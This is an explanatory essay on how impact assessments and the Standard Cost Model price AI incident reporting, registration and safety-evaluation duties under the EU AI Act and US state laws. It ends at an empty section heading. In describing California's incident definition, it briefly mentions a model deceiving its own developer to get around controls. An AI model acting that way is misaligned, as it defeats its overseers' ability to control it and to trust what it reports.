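# Why regulatory impact assessments undervalue reporting, registration and disclosure duties for AI safety

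## Impact assessments and the AI duties they have to price

Governments usually estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule before they adopt it. The benefit of a duty to report to the authorities is hard to estimate because it depends on what they do with the report, whereas the cost is mostly staff time, which is easy to count. AI law in Europe and the United States now relies heavily on such duties, requiring developers to register systems, report accidents and publish the results of safety tests.

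### What an impact assessment is and who checks it

An impact assessment is the written version of that estimate. It describes the problem, sets out options (normally including doing nothing), and gives the expected costs and benefits of each. The body that proposes the rule also writes the assessment. This is a department of the European Commission in the EU, a ministry in the UK, and a federal agency in the US.

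Officials who have already settled on a policy have a reason to overstate its merits, so governments have another body review their impact assessments. In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose members come from both inside and outside the Commission, reads the drafts and can send them back with a negative opinion. In the UK, the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of independent experts, publishes its view of whether a ministry's evidence is fit for purpose. Both bodies judge the quality of the analysis and leave the policy to politicians. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs does a similar job for US federal rules.

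Some rules never get an impact assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the EU requires one when a proposal will probably have a major impact or involve major spending, and whenever the Commission has a choice between policy options. The Commission nevertheless wrote no separate assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that it proposed in November 2025. It argued that the changes were technical, but several groups that Niestadt surveys dispute this. It did publish an estimate of the administrative costs firms would save.

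Assessments also miss whatever legislators add later. The Commission's 2021 assessment covered its original AI Act proposal, which already contained a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report serious incidents. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, during negotiations. The 2021 assessment therefore could not have priced the duties in that chapter. The US state laws began as legislators' bills, outside the federal process for assessing agency rules.

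### The cost terms

An *information obligation* is a legal duty to produce, keep or hand over information. One example is the duty of a firm that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs to enter that product in an EU database. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists such software among its examples of high-risk AI.

The *administrative cost* is what the firm spends to meet its information obligations. For the CV software, this is the time people spend collecting and checking the details and filing the entry. Officials price that time with a formula based on hours and wages.

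The *administrative burden* is the part of that cost that the firm would not bear without the legal duty. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more computing power than nearly all others. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), developers can put the required information in a system card, the safety document that several large labs already publish by choice. For a lab that already publishes one, the burden is only the work of adding any required information the card lacked.

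A *substantive compliance cost* is the cost of changing a product or process to meet a rule, such as retraining the CV software so it stops marking down applicants who took a career break. EU guidance calls this an adjustment cost.

The distinction between reporting and doing is hard to apply to evaluation reports. Writing up a test for dangerous capabilities takes much less work than designing and running it, so the estimated cost of the duty depends heavily on whether the assessor thinks the law caused the test or only the write-up.

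### Registration

Article 49 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the firm that develops it or sells it under its own name) to register itself and the system before the system goes on the market. The Commission runs the EU database for these registrations under Article 71. The duty covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and public authorities that use these systems must also register. Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go on national registers instead.

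Providers must register a system that falls within a listed area even if they decide it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but after a dispute the legislators kept a shorter version. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus as adopted in July, removes from the entry the summary of the provider's grounds for thinking the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The provider must still document its reasoning, and national authorities can request it. A journalist can see from the entry which exemption the provider used but has no such right to request the reasoning.

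The omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 49 and 71 are outside those sections and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and for Annex III systems they apply only from 2 December 2027, so on the natural reading providers don't have to register anything before then. Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The register will probably fill slowly, and it will contain the least information about older systems.

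### Incident reporting

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

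According to the text of the Act on SpringLex (2024), the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notice, and under EU product law those measures can include a recall. Anyone trying to value the duty can therefore find in the law a decision that the report should inform.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the duty depends on the same high-risk classification as registration. In practice it begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus also changed the recipient of some reports. If the same company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, which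 forwards the information to the national authority.

The European Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance on all this. It published a draft that September. The accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), gives the aims of the duty as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

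Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a reporting duty. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025 and most of the large developers signed, specifies deadlines for reporting without "undue delay": two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

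The scope of this duty is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it depends on a single definition, which requires that an incident *lead to* one of the listed harms. A dangerous event that a developer catches in time may well fall outside it. The paper points to two events in 2026. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of code packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

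California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, adds that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes at least one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

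New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The reports are short and go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the required contents as the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

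Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. All three could be short-lived. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft US Senate bill that would override state AI laws.

Governments and companies have also made promises without legal force. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Its signatories commit themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", including alerts about serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). But they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, and say they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline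 for alerts and name no body to receive them.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list a day later had nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

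### Evaluation reporting

An evaluation report describes what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The EU obtains these reports mainly through the code of practice. A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and then a model report for each model with systemic risk. The model report describes the risk assessment, test results and safeguards. The AI Office should normally have it by the time the model goes on the EU market, and the public gets at most a summary.

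The underlying duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks have applied since August 2025. They also bind developers that did not sign, such as Meta, but those developers can show compliance in other ways. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a developer complies; a signature does not. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

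Under SB 53, most of the information goes to the public instead. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report. Goodwin lists the report's required contents, which include summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, under a provision that the office reproduces. New York will require the same frameworks and transparency reports from January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

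Developers largely decide what their disclosures contain. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A thin report and a thorough one could both satisfy the law, but their costs would differ greatly, and presumably so would their value to readers.

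### Who uses the information

Legislators mostly expected regulators to be the readers. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), justify incident reports on the ground that government needs them to monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. In the EU, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents created under the AI Act, though since the omnibus they request them from the market surveillance authority.

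Other developers could use an incident report to check their own models for the same fault. None of the laws described here gives a company the right to see a competitor's report. The Paris Call, which mentions sharing between AI companies, comes closest. Outside researchers and the public can read the published frameworks and system cards, and eventually the EU database, but they see incidents only in aggregate. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, so in December 2026 nobody outside government can read an official account of what developers reported in the law's first year.

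## How the Standard Cost Model prices a reporting duty

Most EU governments and the European Commission use the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of information obligations. The model multiplies the time a firm needs to produce a piece of information by the cost of that time, then scales the result up to all the firms the law covers. The SCM Network's *International standard cost model manual* (2005), a joint handbook of the countries using the model, calls it "the most widely applied methodology for measuring administrative costs".

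### Why the Dutch measured only paperwork

The model comes from the Netherlands, where governments had worried since the late 1980s about what regulation cost business. Wegrich (2009), in *The Administrative Burden Reduction Policy Boom in Europe*, recounts that early attempts to measure the whole cost failed because the task looked too complex and the benefits of the rules were hard to account for. The Dutch then narrowed the question to information obligations, because their cost is easy to measure. The model has therefore never measured benefits, partly because the people who shaped it did not know how to.

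Researchers and consultants spent about a decade refining the method. Torriti (2012), in *Standard Cost Model*, credits the original design to Nijsen and Vellinga, who published it in 2002, and says that the Dutch, British and Italian governments used simplified versions. One early Dutch estimate of the administrative cost of all regulation was €16.4 billion, or 3.6% of GDP. Ministers could aim to cut such a total by a set percentage, and other governments soon wanted one too. Dutch and Danish officials toured Europe to promote the model. By the end of 2007, 15 of the 29 countries Wegrich studied had programmes based on it.

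According to the European Commission's *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'* (2009), the Commission proposed its own method in October 2005, drawing on the national variants, and put the instructions in an annex to its Impact Assessment Guidelines. Wegrich thinks the Commission was partly defending itself, since national measurements had attributed 30 to 50% of all burdens to EU law.

The model has since spread beyond the EU. The Office of the Prime Minister of Kosovo (2024) describes its use there on new policies and draft laws. Interest in the burdens it measures is also growing again. The OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business* finds that burden reduction is moving up governments' reform agendas.

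### From a legal text to a yearly cost

*Measuring Administrative Costs* (2014), a manual by Northern Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment, sets out the method step by step. It draws on the international manual and largely copies the UK's. The assessor first lists every information obligation in the legal text. They then divide each obligation into data requirements, which are the separate pieces of information the firm has to supply, and list the activities that produce each one.

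The short incident reports under New York's RAISE Act are a convenient example because they have only four data requirements. Finding the date of the incident may take one activity, looking it up in a log. Explaining why the event qualifies takes several, because someone has to reconstruct what the model did, ask a lawyer whether that meets the legal definition, and write down the answer.

The assessor then counts the firms that have to report, estimates how often each one will file, and splits them into groups if costs vary much by size or industry. A few typical firms then say in interviews how long each activity takes and what kind of employee does it. If interviews are impractical, experts estimate the times. The assessor uses the answers to set one standard time for a "normally efficient business", meaning one that handles its paperwork neither better nor worse than could reasonably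 be expected. Experts review the plan before the interviews and the results after them.

The rest is multiplication:

**C = (W × T) × (N × F)**

- C is the yearly administrative cost of one information obligation.
- W is the hourly cost of the person doing the work, including overheads and other non-wage costs.
- T is the number of hours that one report takes.
- N is the number of firms that must report.
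- F is the number of reports that each firm files in a year.

W × T is therefore the price of one report, and N × F is the number of reports. W usually comes from official wage statistics and T from the interviews. If an outside accountant or law firm does part of the work, the assessor prices those hours at the outsider's rate and adds their cost to the price of the report. The administrative cost of a whole law is the sum of C over all its information obligations.

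The assessor calculates the administrative burden by subtracting the cost of "business as usual", the work that firms would do without the law, from the administrative cost, C. If *s* is the share of the work that is business as usual, the burden is C × (1 − *s*). Keeping accounts is the standard example, since most firms would keep some even if no law required it.

### An invented example

Suppose that 300 AI providers each file two incident reports a year, that each report takes 20 hours, and that an hour costs €50. These numbers are invented. Each report then costs €1,000, and the providers file 600 a year, so the duty costs €600,000 a year.

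If the interviews had produced a figure of 40 hours, the cost would be €1.2 million. Now suppose 20 hours is right, but providers would do half the work anyway because a sensible firm investigates a serious accident for its own reasons. The administrative cost stays at €600,000, but the burden falls to €300,000.

| Hours per report | Share of the work firms would do anyway | Administrative cost per year | Administrative burden per year |
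|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| 40 | None | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| 20 | Half | €600,000 | €300,000 |
| 40 | Half | €1,200,000 | €600,000 |

A percentage error in one input produces the same percentage error in the result. Errors in different inputs can cancel out, and so can differences of approach. One assessor might count only the 20 hours spent writing the report and attribute all of it to the law. Another might include the investigation, for a total of 40 hours, and assume that firms would have done half of that work anyway. Both would arrive at a burden of €600,000, although they disagree about what the duty consists of.

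For AI incidents, the number of reports is probably the hardest input to estimate. Tax returns fall due on fixed dates, so an official can look up how many firms file them. Serious incidents follow no schedule, and a new duty has no past filings to count, so F is a forecast of how often AI systems will cause harm. If each provider had one reportable incident every five years instead of two a year, the cost would drop from €600,000 to €60,000.

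### How the UK and EU versions differ

The UK and the Commission kept the same core formula but applied it to different sets of rules and counted different costs. Torriti's 2007 chapter, *The Standard Cost Model*, compares the two versions as they stood in the mid-2000s. The UK measured every rule then in force to find their total cost to the economy. It counted costs to businesses, including charities, and priced mainly labour and overheads. The Commission designed its version for individual proposals with heavy information obligations. It also counted costs to citizens and public authorities that have to supply information, and included expenses other than staff time where these mattered.

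In the Commission's version, the assessor also subtracts the cost of any existing duties that the new law removes, which gives a net cost. If the 300 providers in the example already spent €200,000 a year on national incident reports, and a new EU duty replaced those reports, the net cost would be €400,000.

One-off costs can matter even more. Suppose each provider spends 100 hours setting up a procedure for spotting and escalating incidents. At €50 an hour, the total across all providers is €1.5 million, two and a half times the yearly cost of the reports. The Commission's version of the model allows assessors to include such costs. The UK left them out when it measured the cost of existing rules, though officials were supposed to add them when assessing a new one.

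The Commission and the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment also treated business-as-usual costs differently. The Commission distinguished the total cost from the part the law causes. The Department explains in its manual that it measures the total because firms build these activities into their ordinary work and separating them is difficult in practice. The UK ran into this problem near the end of its measurement. According to Torriti, the data its consultants had already collected did not show which costs were business as usual, so officials made a rough correction by assigning weights to some 300 information obligations instead of going back through all 20,000.

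The Commission's definition of administrative costs also includes monitoring that a firm does to provide the required information. An assessor pricing an evaluation report could therefore count the cost of the dangerous-capability test as well as the write-up, if the developer ran the test only to complete the report.

### How reliable the estimates are

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment describes its estimates as "indicative rather than statistically representative" because the samples are small and the firms are not chosen at random. A representative survey would take too long and cost too much. The manual instead tells departments to apply the method consistently, so that any errors tend to be in the same direction.

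This is a reasonable way to track change. If estimates are 30% too high both this year and in three years, the percentage change between them is still right. But the approach doesn't help an official weigh a cost against a benefit, because the estimate of the benefit won't contain the same error.

According to Torriti, about three businesses were interviewed per sector. The UK's consultants carried out 8,500 interviews for 20,000 information obligations, which means many obligations must have shared an interview or gone without one. Departments did not know how many businesses they regulated, so N was uncertain as well as T. In his later article, Torriti calls the resulting baseline "far from being scientifically exact".

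The Italian government tested the interview method in a pilot on 19 permits and other obligations in 2005 and 2006. The manuals assume that around four firms out of five will report similar costs, and that the average of these is close to the cost for a normally efficient business. *Evaluating administrative burdens through SCM*, by Cavallo, Coco and Martelli, who worked on the pilot, reports that this seldom happened and that going back to the firms narrowed the differences only a little. Italy has about 4.5 million small and medium-sized firms, and the paper concludes that estimating a normal cost for all of them from five interviews was "almost meaningless".

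The easiest way to recruit small firms was through business associations, but this created a conflict of interest because many small firms pay others to do their paperwork, mainly those same associations. The Italian government therefore gave the survey to its national statistics office, which used samples of 40 to 50 firms and weighted the answers to represent the whole population. Firms with fewer than five employees could not answer the detailed questions, so experts estimated their costs.

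AI incident reporting would pose a different problem for the method. The UK used expert panels instead of interviews for rules that were especially complex, applied infrequently or affected only a few organisations. A duty on frontier model developers to report serious incidents meets all three conditions. The standard time would probably depend on the judgement of a few people, and most people who know how long such a report takes work for the companies that have to file it.

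Companies have a reason to give high figures, and Torriti cites earlier research that found industry tends to exaggerate the cost of environmental rules. Ministries have a reason to give low figures for rules they propose. The Dutch set up an independent watchdog, Actal, to check ministries' estimates. Wegrich found that few of the countries that copied the Dutch model also set up a watchdog.

Even an accurate average can mislead, because the same cost weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one. Torriti gives the example of two companies that each spend €600 a year on an information obligation. This is 0.01% of turnover for a company with revenue of €6 million, but 2% for one with revenue of €30,000. Similarly, a large AI laboratory and a ten-person start-up could each spend 20 hours on an incident report, but those hours would take up a much larger share of the start-up's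 resources.

### Costs that the model leaves out

The model also omits many costs. Torriti lists fees paid to the government, equipment, and indirect costs such as innovation lost while staff fill in forms. The model leaves out substantive compliance costs too, for which the OECD's *Regulatory Compliance Cost Assessment Guidance* gives governments a separate method.

For AI reporting duties, one gap is the cost to the authority that receives the reports. The Commission's version counts public bodies only where they have to supply information themselves. It would include a public employment agency that registers its CV-sorting software, but not a regulator's time spent reading an incident report. In the invented example, if an official spent ten hours on each report at €40 an hour, reading them would add €240,000 a year. The duty would achieve very little if the regulator didn't read the reports.

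Delay could cost even more. If finishing a model report for the EU's AI Office holds up a launch by a week, the developer loses a week of sales and its customers wait a week for the product, but the formula includes only the hours spent writing the report.

Confidential reports can also leak. A report on an AI model would interest competitors and anyone trying to get around the model's safeguards. The expected loss is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do, and interviewing firms about their hours won't establish either number.

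Legal exposure is harder to classify. A firm that reports an incident gives the authority evidence that could lead to a fine or help someone sue. If its lawyers spend a day on the wording, that day is counted in T, provided the interviewer asks about it. The model leaves out the fine itself. For society as a whole this is mostly correct, since fines and damages transfer money without using up resources. The loss to society comes from what firms do to avoid them, such as writing vaguer reports or investigating less thoroughly.

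The strongest objection for AI safety is that the model values reporting time at what the firm pays for it, which may be less than the value of the safety work staff would otherwise do. The people who can explain an incident are often the ones who should be fixing it, and New York will give them 72 hours to report. If experienced safety staff are scarce, the firm can't simply buy more hours, so reporting takes time away from safety work. If that work were worth three times their pay, the duty in the example would cost €1.8 million. Torriti proposes that officials measure this by asking firms what else they would do with the time, then following a small sample to see whether they do it.

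A critic of AI reporting duties can therefore fairly say that the model understates their cost. The model can also overstate it, by including business-as-usual costs or by assuming that every firm obeys the law. Torriti cites a British finding that 42% of businesses failed to comply with some part of food safety rules. If AI providers filed only half the reports they owed, they would spend €300,000 instead of €600,000. But the authority would also receive half the information, so an assessor who adjusts the cost for non-compliance has to adjust the benefit too.

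Nobody has added up these errors for an AI duty, but the omitted costs, especially delay and diverted safety work, could easily exceed those the formula includes. They will also vary greatly between duties. For example, staff can put off updating a register entry until they are less busy, but they can't put off an incident report.

### What officials can and cannot use it for

The model is still useful for its original purpose, which is to find the parts of a law that take up the most time and see whether that time falls. Because it prices each activity separately, an assessor might notice, for instance, that providers spend six of their 20 hours re-entering data the regulator already holds, and could remove those hours without losing any information.

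The manual does not require officials to judge whether a regulation is reasonable. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment leaves that judgment to the wider impact assessment, which should weigh each option's costs and benefits alongside the administrative burden. The Office of the Prime Minister of Kosovo likewise calls the model a diagnostic tool. An official who rejects a reporting duty because the model gives it a high cost is therefore using the model in a way its instructions do not support.

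Some economists also question what society gains when the price falls. Weigel (2019), in *Standard Cost Model*, sets out the usual argument that cutting unnecessary paperwork frees resources for better uses and so fosters growth. Torriti doubts that large firms respond this way. Filling in two fewer forms a year does not change how a company organises itself, and its administrators stay in their jobs. In the invented example, each provider would save 40 hours a year, about one working week for one person. That week has some value, but the model cannot show whether the firm would use it productively, and Torriti says no evidence from the model could settle the question. Weigel, who presented a critical appraisal of the model in 2008, also acknowledges shortcomings and says they have prompted work on a new version, "SCM 2.0".

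Supporters can reply that a narrow measure is cheap, comparable and hard to dispute. It is cheap for a single duty, because an assessor needs only a wage table, a count of firms and a few interviews. Measuring a whole body of law costs much more. Torriti reports that the Commission's exercise cost around €20 million.

Comparisons work better within one government that applies one set of instructions than across countries. Cavallo and colleagues say that some of the model's basic concepts need stricter definitions before different countries can apply them consistently. Di Mascio, Natalini and Stolfi found in *The implementation of administrative burden reduction policy* that Germany, France, Italy and Spain carried out burden reduction in different ways.

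The model's arithmetic is open to inspection, which makes its figures easier to test than a vague complaint about red tape. A trade association that rejects the €600,000 has to say whether it objects to the hours, the wage or the number of reports. The inputs are still judgements, though, so the figures can be disputed. A different but equally reasonable estimate of how much of the work firms would do anyway can halve the result.

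The model's narrowness has been its main political attraction. Wegrich observes that its promoters always present it as apolitical, because it measures paperwork and does not assess a policy's aims. Ministries could accept it without feeling that anyone was attacking their laws. He also suggests that the officials and consultants who spread the model may have turned "better regulation" into a project about the quantity of rules, crowding out work on their quality, including impact assessment. He offers this as one possible reading, alongside the more cynical one that the reforms were mostly for show, and leaves both for others to test.

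## What EU and UK burden-reduction programmes counted and what evaluators found

A cost estimate from the Standard Cost Model has little effect until a government promises to reduce the cost. A *reduction target* commits the government to cutting measured burdens by a set percentage. An *offsetting rule*, such as "one in, one out", requires a ministry that adds a burden to remove an existing one at least as large. Under either policy, officials who abolish a reporting duty get credit for the paperwork saved, with no deduction for the loss of the reports, because the model doesn't measure what the authority did with them.

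### How a target scores a cut

Suppose a ministry has to cut the invented incident-reporting duty by 25%. The 300 providers file 600 reports a year at €1,000 each, so the ministry needs to save €150,000. Any of these changes would be enough:

| Change | Yearly saving | What the authority stops receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in automatically the data it already holds (six hours per report) | €180,000 | Nothing |
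| Drop the explanation of the cause (six hours per report) | €180,000 | The cause of every incident |
| Exempt the 100 smallest providers | €200,000 | A third of the reports |
| Abolish the duty | €600,000 | Everything |

Automatic filling and dropping the explanation count equally toward the target, although only dropping the explanation removes information an investigator would want. Dropping it is also easier, because it takes only a short amendment, whereas automatic filling needs new software and perhaps a negotiation with another agency about sharing data. A conscientious ministry can still choose automatic filling, but it would do more work for the same credit.

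Offsetting rules make it harder to introduce new duties. Under "one in, one out", a ministry introducing this duty would have to remove €600,000 of other burdens. Under "one in, three out", which the UK adopted for a time, it would have to remove €1.8 million. The required amount doesn't depend on how useful the reports would be, even if they would prevent a disaster.

Supporters of these rules reasonably argue that the officials who write a reporting duty don't have to spend the hours it takes to comply, and have little reason to check whether old duties are still needed. A numerical target with a deadline, even a crude one, is harder for them to ignore than a general instruction to review reporting with care.

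### The EU's first target

In January 2007 the Commission launched its first large programme, which aimed to cut the administrative burdens of EU law by 25% by 2012. National leaders endorsed the goal that March. Consultants measured 72 laws in 13 policy areas and estimated a baseline of €123.8 billion a year. At the end of 2012 the Commission reported that it had proposed cuts worth €40.9 billion, or 33% of the baseline. The Parliament and the Council had adopted €30.8 billion of those cuts, almost exactly 25% of the baseline.

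More than half of the adopted savings came from a 2010 directive that told tax authorities to accept electronic invoices on the same terms as paper ones. The Commission valued this change at about €18 billion a year. It is a good example of what a target can achieve, since businesses could save time without the tax authorities losing any information. But the €18 billion was a potential saving that depended on all firms giving up paper invoices, and the Commission counted it before they had.

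Another measure did reduce the information available, by letting governments exempt the smallest companies from some of their duties to draw up and publish accounts. Suppliers and lenders who had used those accounts would need another way to judge whether a small company could pay its debts. The programme's total counted a euro saved this way the same as a euro saved on postage.

A group of outside advisers led by Edmund Stoiber, a former premier of Bavaria, monitored the programme. In the group's final 2014 report, the majority asked for a new reduction target and an offsetting rule. Four members with backgrounds in trade unions and in consumer, environmental and public health groups dissented, arguing that the approach treated regulation mainly as a cost. Better measurement of hours could not have settled the disagreement, because it was about what to count.

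### Reviewing laws one at a time

By then the Commission had changed its approach. Its Regulatory Fitness and Performance programme (REFIT), which began in December 2012, had no overall percentage target. Officials instead assessed whether individual laws or groups of laws still achieved their aims at a reasonable cost, which for a reporting duty means asking who uses the reports.

In a review completed in 2017, the European Commission examined both the costs and the benefits of environmental reporting. Officials identified 181 reporting obligations in 58 EU laws, most of them on national governments, and estimated their total cost at about €22 million a year. They concluded that the benefits, such as better enforcement and better public information, outweighed the cost. This conclusion rests on judgement, because they did not put a monetary value on the benefits. They still found reports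 worth simplifying, and in 2019 legislators cut some of the paperwork by changing the reporting rules in ten laws.

In a 2018 report on how the Commission reviews existing laws, the European Court of Auditors found that REFIT's rationale was unclear, as were the criteria for deciding which initiatives belonged to it. The auditors also wanted new laws to have clearer clauses on monitoring and later review. Such clauses matter to anyone who wants to cut reporting duties on the basis of evidence, because officials can only evaluate a law if somebody has collected information about its effects.

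In 2016 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed that the Commission would look into burden-reduction targets for particular sectors. The Commission decided against them in 2017 because it preferred to judge each law on the evidence and thought a general target would be arbitrary. It adopted a general target in 2023.

### One in, one out

Ursula von der Leyen promised an EU offsetting rule when she became Commission president in 2019. That year the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, studied the idea's feasibility in a report for the German economics ministry. The researchers compared national systems and found they mostly dealt with costs, while the Commission's existing procedures were supposed to weigh costs against benefits. They considered an EU rule feasible, but only if it kept that balance and the Commission quantified costs much more consistently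 than it had been.

The Commission applied the rule in full from 2022. It estimates both administrative and substantive compliance costs but requires offsets only for administrative burdens. These come from information obligations, which are often the cheapest part of a law. A law that makes a company file a €1,000 report therefore needs a matching cut, while one that makes it redesign a product for €10 million does not. The Commission had a practical reason for this choice, since few people would want it to drop an old safety standard to make room for a new one.

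For the first full year, the Commission claimed a net saving of €7.3 billion. It based this figure on proposals, which the Parliament and the Council could still change or reject.

### The present targets and the omnibus laws

In March 2023 von der Leyen announced a 25% cut in the burden of reporting requirements. Her second Commission, which took office in December 2024, extended the target to all administrative burdens and set a 35% target for small and medium-sized firms. It aims to meet both by the end of its term in 2029. Its baseline is €150 billion a year, so the 25% target means a cut of €37.5 billion a year.

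The main tool is the omnibus, a single proposal that amends several laws at once. According to the European Commission's policy paper *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), ten omnibus packages and some other proposals should save businesses and administrations at least €15 billion a year, or 40% of the target, once legislators adopt them.

Political support for more cuts remains strong. Euronews' *13 EU countries call for 'deep cleaning' of European laws* (2026) describes an alliance led by Austria that wants a systematic review of how new rules would affect businesses. Bonini's *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission's 2027 work programme, presented in November, continues the simplification drive and withdraws 18 proposals.

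The first package, Omnibus I, amended one directive that makes companies report on their environmental and social impact and another that makes them check their supply chains for abuses. The final version, which legislators adopted in February 2026, reduced the number of companies each directive covers, according to *By invitation only*, a report by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Exempting a company from a long report saves a lot of hours, so this kind of cut counts heavily towards a burden-reduction target.

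Some users of the reports objected, including the European Central Bank, which warned in its May 2025 opinion on the proposal that it would have less data for assessing climate-related risks to the financial system if fewer companies reported. Legislators had the Commission's estimate in euros of the administrative savings, but it made no deduction for the lost data, and the bank did not estimate the value of that data either.

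Most proposals in this period came without a full assessment that could have brought the two together. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, cites a count by the European Parliament's research service of 80 legislative proposals since December 2024. Of these, 18 had an impact assessment, 25 had or were due to have a shorter analytical document, and 37 had neither. Some of the 37 may have been too minor to need an impact assessment.

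### The Ombudsman's finding

Several civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Her inquiry covered Omnibus I, two proposals on migrant smuggling and one on farm policy. The Commission had skipped the impact assessment and public consultation for all of them because it considered them urgent.

The European Ombudsman found in November 2025 that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), which closed the cases the following June, explains why. The Commission's rules allowed exceptions for urgency but did not define it. The Commission had treated its leaders' political priorities as urgent in one case, geopolitical trends in another and social protests in the third. She reasoned that such a broad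 reading would let its leaders declare almost anything urgent.

She also criticised the Commission for keeping poor records of who had granted the exceptions and why, and for being late to publish the analytical documents that replaced assessments. For Omnibus I, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

Who was consulted probably affected the evidence too. Kergueno and colleagues examined a closed meeting in February 2025 that replaced a public consultation on Omnibus I. Business interests made up at least two thirds of the 110 organisations on the Commission's list, and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Officials will learn much more about the cost of reports than about their use when they meet mostly with the companies that write them and with few of the investors, regulators and campaigners who use them.

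The Commission maintains that it had objective reasons to act quickly in all three cases. The Ombudsman's finding was about procedure, and she did not examine whether the claimed savings were right or whether the reports were worth keeping. Her inquiry did not cover the AI Act changes. The Commission gave a different reason for not writing an assessment of those.

### What the 2026 revision changes

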